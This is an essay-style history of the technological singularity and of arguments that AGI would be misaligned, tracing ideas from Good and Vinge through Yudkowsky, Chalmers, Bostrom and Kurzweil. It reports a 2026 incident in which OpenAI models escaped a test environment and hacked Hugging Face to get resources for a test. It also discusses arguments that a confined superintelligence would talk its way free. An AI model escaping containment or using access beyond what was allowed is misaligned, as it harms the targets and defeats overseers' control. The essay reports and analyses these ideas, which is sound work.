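# The technological singularity and the case for misaligned AGI: how the two accounts relate

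## What "singularity" and "misaligned AGI" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology changes so fast or so deeply that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. Most accounts of it depend on machines that are more intelligent than people. A separate set of arguments, about misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), starts from the same machines and holds that they would pursue goals their makers did not intend. Writers on both subjects expect people to stop being the most intelligent beings on Earth, often by similar dates. Those who write about the singularity describe this change as humanity's next step, while those who write about misaligned AGI describe it as the likely end of humanity.

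Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist who is the singularity's best-known advocate, is among the hopeful. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described AI as "a way of us expanding who we are" and said it "did not come from Mars". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people will probably not survive it. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

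The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that the singularity had arrived and would be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By contrast, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) included the summer's break-ins in a review of the year titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

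Different dates do not explain the disagreement. Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that fears misaligned AI, expects a system able to match an AI company's own researchers in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Not everyone who fears misaligned AI thinks the worst outcome is the most likely. Wennerberg also quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, an estimate someone can hold and still expect to survive.

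### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Burden et al. (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he deliberately left open what such an intellect would run on.

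Recursive self-improvement is the process that might lead from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems improve AI systems, and each gain makes the next one easier to reach. This compounding is missing when a program tunes another program's settings, because the tuner gets no better at tuning. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call that limited kind of improvement "weak" and reserve "strong" for systems that improve their own capacity to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. They also distinguish three terms that overlap in the field: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that the mechanism might cause, and a singularity is the state at the end.

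A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. It need not be conscious, hostile or broken in the ordinary sense. The Hugging Face break-in is a small example, which happened while OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two of its models. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by ABC News, the models targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data sets they needed to complete the test. They worked at the task competently, but by means nobody at OpenAI wanted.

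Burden et al. define alignment as behaviour that accords with the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A machine could therefore be aligned with its owner and still be disastrous for everyone else. The usual argument that AGI would be misaligned relies on two claims: that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that very different goals give an agent reasons to use the same means, such as staying in operation (instrumental convergence).

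### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, a computing pioneer who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

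Ulam's one-sentence summary mentions neither computers nor intelligence, and we can't tell from it whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even an infinite one, and perhaps one of them had that in mind. Vinge (1993) made the term popular with the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

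The machines came in with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". By that he meant roughly what later writers call a superintelligence. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs:

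1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each new machine will do the same in its turn.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore rise in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
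6. People will then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good supported the opening premise partly by guessing at the cost. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning behind the third step: a machine more intelligent than people is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design something better than the best thing people can design. So if people designed the machine, it can design something better than itself.

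Chalmers (2010) then rebuilt the argument from three premises in *The Singularity*. First, there will be human-level AI. Second, if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Third, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disasters, a lack of desire to build the machines, and active prevention. The conclusion therefore depends on what people choose to do, and anyone who campaigns to halt AI development is proposing a defeater.

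Good's steps leave open how large each improvement is. Suppose every machine beats its predecessor, but by half the previous margin, so that their abilities run 100, 110, 115, 117.5. Each machine designs a better one, as the fourth step requires, but none reaches 120. Good needs a further premise about the size of the gains to conclude that an explosion will occur.

Most people who quote the passage stop just before Good's proviso about docility, including Chalmers and the compiler of organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The documentary film-maker James Barrat objected to this omission. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he reads the full sentence to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so it would have to tell them.

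Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote about himself in 1998, aged eighty-two, on receiving a computing award. Good quoted his old opening line and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition. This reversal does not affect the first five steps of the argument. Good had lost faith in the proviso, so he had held, thirty-three years apart, both of the positions that now divide the field, on the same premises.

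### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" to mean so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to sort out the meanings. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had founded and Soares now leads, he described three schools of thought and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself. People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, so they expect too little. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

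Vinge's school is called the event horizon. It holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did.

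Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. This supplies the premise about size that Good's argument lacked. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing until it meets a physical limit.

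Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that somebody will build tools that improve on human intelligence. Those tools would let intelligence improve itself, and the resulting minds would make the future strange. But he held that the strong claims contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecaster contradicts the event horizon by guessing what superhuman minds will do. The forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because minds that run at the speed of transistors would outpace a trend that human engineers produced. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If nothing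 after superhuman intelligence is predictable, nobody can predict a surge to the physical limits.

The absolute version of the event horizon is hard to defend. A weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. Arguments about misaligned AGI rely on similar predictions about the outcome a very capable system would reach, and seldom on predictions about the steps it would take. Most people who make these arguments come from the intelligence explosion school. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, the related site LessWrong broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion sense of "singularity".

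Those who announced the singularity in 2026 used the term more loosely. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collected statements from Elon Musk, Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's evidence was that incorporations through one of its products had more than doubled and new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. These figures fit the core claim of accelerating change, but they are weak evidence for a loop of self-improving machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closer to the older meaning. In a speech to the International Monetary Fund (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he quoted Vinge and announced that "the singularity is here", by which he mainly meant that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole. He expected "great wealth and potentially great peril".

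### Three kinds of fast growth

Part of the confusion is mathematical. People call anything that speeds up "exponential", but exponential growth never reaches infinity, whereas hyperbolic growth does so at a finite date. The table shows how a quantity grows under three rules, each of which takes it from 1 now to 2 in ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
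| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no meaningful value |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no meaningful value |

Under exponential growth, here 2^(t/10), the quantity doubles every ten years forever. Double exponential growth has an exponential in the exponent, here 2^(2^(t/10) − 1), so the quantity doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third. By year 100 it has 308 digits but is still finite. Under hyperbolic growth, here 20/(20 − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with ten years, then five, then two and a half. These intervals add up to twenty years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 20.

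The equation dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the quantity and a is a constant, covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. If k is 0, N grows in proportion to its size and the curve is exponential. If k is above 0, the percentage growth rate rises as N gets larger, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table has k equal to 1.

Yudkowsky proposed a process of this kind in 1996, in an essay he later marked obsolete. AIs that design computers double the computers' speed in two years. Because the AIs run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers treats this as the strictest sense of "singularity" and adds that the laws of physics rule out the infinity. He prefers to use the word for Good's explosion, whether or not anything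 becomes infinite.

World population is a test of how seriously to take such a date. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* explains that they fitted the equation above to twenty-four historical estimates and found k close to 1. The day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, which used data up to 2023, also found hyperbolic growth, in a phase that began around 1700, with the infinity at about 2030. A formula can describe centuries of real growth and still fail before its singular date, and any formula that predicts an infinite population must fail before then.

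The curves are also hard to tell apart early on. In the table they agree at year 10, and at year 15 the fastest is less than 50% larger than the slowest, so a few years of measured acceleration would not show which curve the world is following. An exponential curve, single or double, also has no special date, so when Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045 he is choosing a threshold on a smooth curve.

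### Where the accounts part

The hopeful and fearful accounts differ on five questions. The first is whether self-improvement becomes a runaway process. Kurzweil's curves are steep but smooth, while many arguments for catastrophe assume a loop in which each improvement leads to more than one other, though it is not obvious that they need this assumption. The second is when it would happen. The two sides give similar dates for human-level AI, but Kurzweil allows sixteen years between that point and the singularity, while some of the people who fear misaligned AI allow months.

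Three questions bear on how the two accounts relate. They are whether people merge with the machines, whether intelligence brings good values with it, and what people should do in the meantime. If people themselves become the superintelligence, they have less need of a docile machine, but otherwise the outcome depends heavily on the machine's goals. The sentence Good wrote in 1965, if true, is a reason to hurry, while his 1998 correction would be a reason to slow down or stop.

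## How one community split in two, 1993 to 2014

In March 1993 NASA held a symposium in Ohio on the science that space exploration might need over the next thousand years. The keynote speakers, according to NASA's *Vision 21*, included the roboticist Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University. Vinge had first written about the Singularity in print ten years earlier, in the magazine Omni, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, contains early versions of both the hopeful account and the fearful one.

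### Vinge's four routes

Vinge began with a forecast. Within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He thought this might happen in any of four ways:

- Computers could become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity.
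- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on faster hardware, and Vinge based his dates on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous decades. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he was specific, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

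Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. In that case, existing computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Chips would become too complex for engineers to design before machines could take over the work, so performance would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never happen. Single processors did stop getting much faster around 2005, but the total computing power available for AI kept growing.

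Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. I. J. Good gave much the same reason for his change of mind in 1998.

Vinge also did not think people could keep such a machine locked up. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or strict rules so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Within a few such years, he argued, the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that led to release. He also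 argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge's prison story is persuasive partly because any reader would want to escape. He gave no reason why a machine would want to, and much of the later writing on misaligned AGI is an attempt to give one.

Vernor Vinge listed "the physical extinction of the human race" among the possible results, though it wasn't the one that scared him most. Drawing on the ways people treat animals, he suggested that superhuman systems might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some doing nothing but processing signals. He took a little comfort from a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it.

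The second half of the essay covers ways to reach the singularity by enhancing human intelligence, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". The projects he suggested ranged from letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to connecting nerves to silicon. He thought the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

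Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove safer, but regretted that he couldn't show this. He warned that enhancing individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and that because human minds carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, a creature designed from scratch might even be kinder. Still, the best outcome he could describe was one in which "humans themselves would become their own successors". Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is a confident version of that hope. Vinge also gave the fearful account, claiming that people can neither prevent nor contain a superhuman machine. He did not choose between the two accounts, and ended by saying that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

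### Yudkowsky's hurry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the case for misaligned AGI, traced his career to a sentence by Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged seventeen, he published "Staring into the Singularity", in which he calculated that computing speed would double at ever-shorter intervals until it became infinite.

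Yudkowsky announced the essay on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits. His message, *Sites* (1996), summed up the essay's practical advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It also advertised his guide to enhancing human intelligence, so he was interested in that as well as AI. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were part of the same circle. When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, Bostrom argued that the singularity was only one possible scenario, and Vinge replied that he liked to look at it that way too.

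In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about what his younger self had believed. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs his argument of 1997 for building a superintelligence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every action is equally good, so this possibility can't count for or against any of them.
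3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. People have argued about the question for so long that it is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could answer it.
6. People should therefore build a superintelligence.

He also answered the objection that the machine would wipe out humanity. He argued that either this would be the right thing to do, which he saw no reason to believe, or there was no right thing to do, in which case nobody could object to building the machine.

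The early steps are stronger than they look. Someone who is 90% sure that nothing matters can still let the other 10% decide what to do, because if nothing matters, there is no reason to prefer one action over another. The gap comes after the fifth step, since a machine could work out what is right and then do something else. Yudkowsky concluded that he had imagined "should" as a force that compels any mind that grasps it, without noticing that this was an assumption. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), he also blamed his refusal to define intelligence. He had watched researchers define it as something easy and then announce that they had built it, so he avoided definitions, which allowed sloppy reasoning. Left undefined, "intelligence" could easily cover both the power to rearrange the world and the wisdom to do it well.

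Yudkowsky wrote these recollections to teach a lesson, and he warned that he didn't trust his memory and found his old writings too painful to reread. But *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), written during the period, confirms the urgency and adds a motive. It named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to exterminate humanity, through war, and AI as the means of rescue. Yudkowsky wanted a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed, and he thought the project might have to move to Australia or China. He already believed that a new technology could kill everyone and that very little time remained, though he later changed his mind about which technology to fear most.

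In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that the plan called for, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as co-founders. In a note he added to the plan after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team would design the seed AI. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Institute told supporters that it had argued since 2000 that self-improving AI was a risk to human survival. That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding plan, which presented self-improving AI as the best protection against extinction.

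### The premise he gave up and the one he kept

Yudkowsky's change of mind took about two years. By 2000 he had begun to study how to give an AI a morality, as he recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008). At first this was only a contingency plan, according to a summary of the post on LessWrong, the discussion site he later founded. He meant to write a small supplement to a longer paper on designing AI, but when he sent it to the Extropians in April 2001, under the heading *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

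In 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would be good whatever its design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute published in 2001, he asked whether a mind of human ability or beyond would benefit the world, and described the design features that would make it benevolent.

Yudkowsky did not slow down until late 2002, by his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had treated friendliness as a problem to solve without believing that he could fail, and had assumed that if humanity survived, the singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Then he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would really have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He decided to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to write code, which was embarrassing to say among AGI researchers, who respected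 people with code or funding.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes giving up the premise that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". It had seemed obvious to him because he had worked out his own ethics by reasoning, and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He still believed that intelligence is "the lever that lifts worlds", but he no longer expected it to get around the laws of physics.

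Yudkowsky first saw the power of a superintelligence as a reason to build one quickly, because he believed it would do good. When he stopped believing this, he came to fear that power, but he could keep nearly everything else he thought about self-improving machines.

Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superintelligence must be good, but to conclude that it would be bad, he needed the further claim that very few of the goals a machine might have would be good for people. He also moved the burden of proof. In 1997 he had treated his ignorance about morality as a reason to build a superintelligence, but by 2008 he thought the only safe policy was not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". A reader could agree with him about machine morality and still reject this policy, for example because delay does harm too.

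The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to it in the comments. Legg expected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Much the same dispute now divides the AI companies that worry about misalignment from the people who want those companies to stop.

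Yudkowsky was not yet one of those people. In the 2008 post he still presented himself as someone who intended to build an AGI and was trying to work out what he was missing.

### The Summits and Chalmers's paper

Despite the reversal of 2002, the Institute's public connection with Kurzweil grew over the next ten years. The Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and the future, took place every year from 2006 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A press release from Singularity University (2012) credits the Institute with founding the Summit in one paragraph, and credits Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, in another. Both can be true if Kurzweil and Thiel started it together with the Institute, which did regard the conference as its own.

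Kurzweil was also setting up a different kind of institution. In February 2009 he and Pete Worden, director of NASA's Ames Research Center, were preparing to open Singularity University with Google as a sponsor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). Graduate students would spend nine weeks learning about one another's fields, from nanotechnology to law, and looking for ways to overcome poverty, hunger and pandemics. By 2012 the university was describing its subject as "exponentially advancing technologies", which covers far more than self-improving machines.

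Outsiders easily confused the two camps. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and took him for a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan later admitted the mistake in the Scientific American article *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

The Summit also brought the subject into academic philosophy. An invitation to speak at the 2009 meeting in New York prompted David Chalmers, already well known for his work on consciousness, to write *The Singularity* (2010). His argument moves from human-level machines (AI) to superhuman ones (AI+) and then to vastly superhuman ones (AI++).

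Chalmers argued for each premise separately. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers ought to be able to produce it too, if necessary by copying a brain in software. AI+ should follow if they use what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get better results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't improve the process to produce a superhuman child. The move to AI++ relies on Good's idea that each machine can design a better one.

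Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, whereas Vinge had predicted the singularity by 2030. Chalmers's argument could therefore still hold even if every forecast by Vinge and Kurzweil failed, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do this decade.

The rest of the paper considers how people might get through the change. Chalmers discussed giving the machines suitable values and testing them inside a sealed virtual world. Like Vinge, he doubted that the seal would hold, because a machine has to affect people to be useful to them, and anything it tells them is already a leak. He then asked what place people would have in a world of AI++, and listed extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He favoured integration, in which people upload their minds to computers and become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers treated controlling the machines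 and joining them as parts of the same problem, while separate groups were beginning to specialise in each.

### The Institute gives up the name

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had given the Institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

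On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web domain singularity.org. It planned to expand the conference to cover energy, biotechnology and entrepreneurship. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute set out to study self-improving AI. The Institute told its supporters that after twelve years of building a movement it could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It put most of the proceeds from the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" to research how to keep a superintelligence from doing harm.

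On 30 January 2013, the organisation announced, "We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI, 2013). It said it had changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It chose such a general name because researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation that sounded narrow or "partisan". It said its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. Neither side described the separation as a quarrel, and the Institute was to remain a co-producer of some later Summits. The documents show that Singularity University wanted a broad subject that would interest business leaders, while the Institute wanted to hire mathematicians.

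The Institute's writers were dropping the word "singularity" as well. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to "forget the word" because it has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and says that his kind of singularity has little to do with Moore's law. LessWrong's *Singularity paper* lists one of his posts as "Optimization and the Singularity". What appears to be the same post is titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects their arguments about how fast self-improvement would go.

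Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the case for misaligned AGI to a wide audience. He explained that people had used the word confusedly, in many senses, and that it had picked up utopian associations, most of them irrelevant to his argument. He preferred more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". Readers could therefore judge his argument without first accepting Kurzweil's growth curves or predicted dates.

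Bostrom kept most of Vinge's list of paths to superintelligence. His chapter on them covers AI, improvements to human biology, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people and machines, and adds the emulation of whole brains in software. But he thought machines were the more likely route, and that brain-computer interfaces, which Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines depends on, were unlikely to produce superintelligence.

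## Kurzweil's account of accelerating returns and merger

Kurzweil still uses the word "singularity", which Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up, and he means something broader by it than a self-improving machine. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined it as a future period when technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed".

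He often calls this a rupture in human history, but he says that mathematically "there is no discontinuity" and growth rates remain finite. It is a rupture only for people whose brains stay as they are, because the curve will look vertical to them. Someone whose mind speeds up along with the technology can still follow it. So Kurzweil rejects the absolute version of Vinge's event horizon, which appears as a "prediction horizon" in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, his dialogue with the transhumanist philosopher Max More. He thinks people can already reason in general terms about what lies beyond it.

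### How the law works

Kurzweil set out his reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and explained some of the steps more fully in an essay that he reissued in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the book's fifteenth anniversary. The law applies to any evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one:

1. Each stage produces the tools for the next. DNA gave life a way to record designs that worked, and later evolution built on the record. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, and now they design computers with computers.
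2. Better tools bring the next stage sooner. Improvements also multiply one another, so the speed and cost-effectiveness of the process grow exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. Computing consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005. This makes the growth rate itself grow.
4. Any single method, or "paradigm", eventually reaches its limits. Its progress follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then flat. As it flattens, investors fund alternatives, and one of them starts a new S-curve.

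Kurzweil's example of the fourth step is the vacuum tube. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors were already selling well in portable radios, and they went on to replace tubes in computers. He counts Moore's law as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, tubes and separate transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

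Kurzweil extends the same pattern to all of history, which he divides into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch.

Kurzweil argues that people tend to forecast by assuming a constant rate of progress, and he gives cases where this led them astray. In 1990, biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that they could finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace, they would have needed ten thousand. But if output doubles every year, the total passes 100% in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

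The fourth step is the most speculative part of the "law." New paradigms arrived in time on four occasions, and Kurzweil infers that they will keep arriving because a firm that stops improving its products goes out of business. To stop the process, he says, "we would have to repeal capitalism." *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes him as treating the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Competition explains why people will look for the next paradigm, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

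### Forty-nine machines and two equations

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The line curved upwards even on a logarithmic vertical axis, where steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

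Choosing famous machines favours the best of each period, but that could hardly account for growth on this scale. Kurzweil fitted the curve 10^(6 × 3.4^(T/100) − 11) to the data, where T is the number of years since 1900. The table gives the curve's values and the doubling times they imply.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
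| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 trillion trillion | 8 months |

This is a double exponential, but a gentle one, because the growth rate takes about 57 years to double.

Kurzweil also offered a simple model to explain the curve. In it, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, since people who know more build better machines. He also assumed that computers help people learn, so W grows at a rate proportional to V. These assumptions give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth.

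To get the upward bend, Kurzweil added spending on computing, E, which grows exponentially in its own right. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy, E times V, so dW/dt = cEW. The percentage growth rate of W is cE, which grows exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. The solution Kurzweil printed is slightly wrong because it simplifies to an exponential of t², which rises faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. His equations and the curve he fitted to the machines do have the double exponential form.

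Kurzweil's curve is smooth and finite partly because his model makes spending on computing, E, depend only on the date. In step 3 of the law, however, people spend more *because* computing has become more cost-effective. If the model made one small change and let E rise in proportion to V, dW/dt would be proportional to W², which is the hyperbolic case, and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Spending could not follow that rule for long, because it can't exceed the size of the economy.

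### Self-improvement as an old trend

In both the essay and the book, Kurzweil says that unenhanced people could not keep up with such progress. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them. They would make themselves even more intelligent and redesign their own thinking to run faster. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

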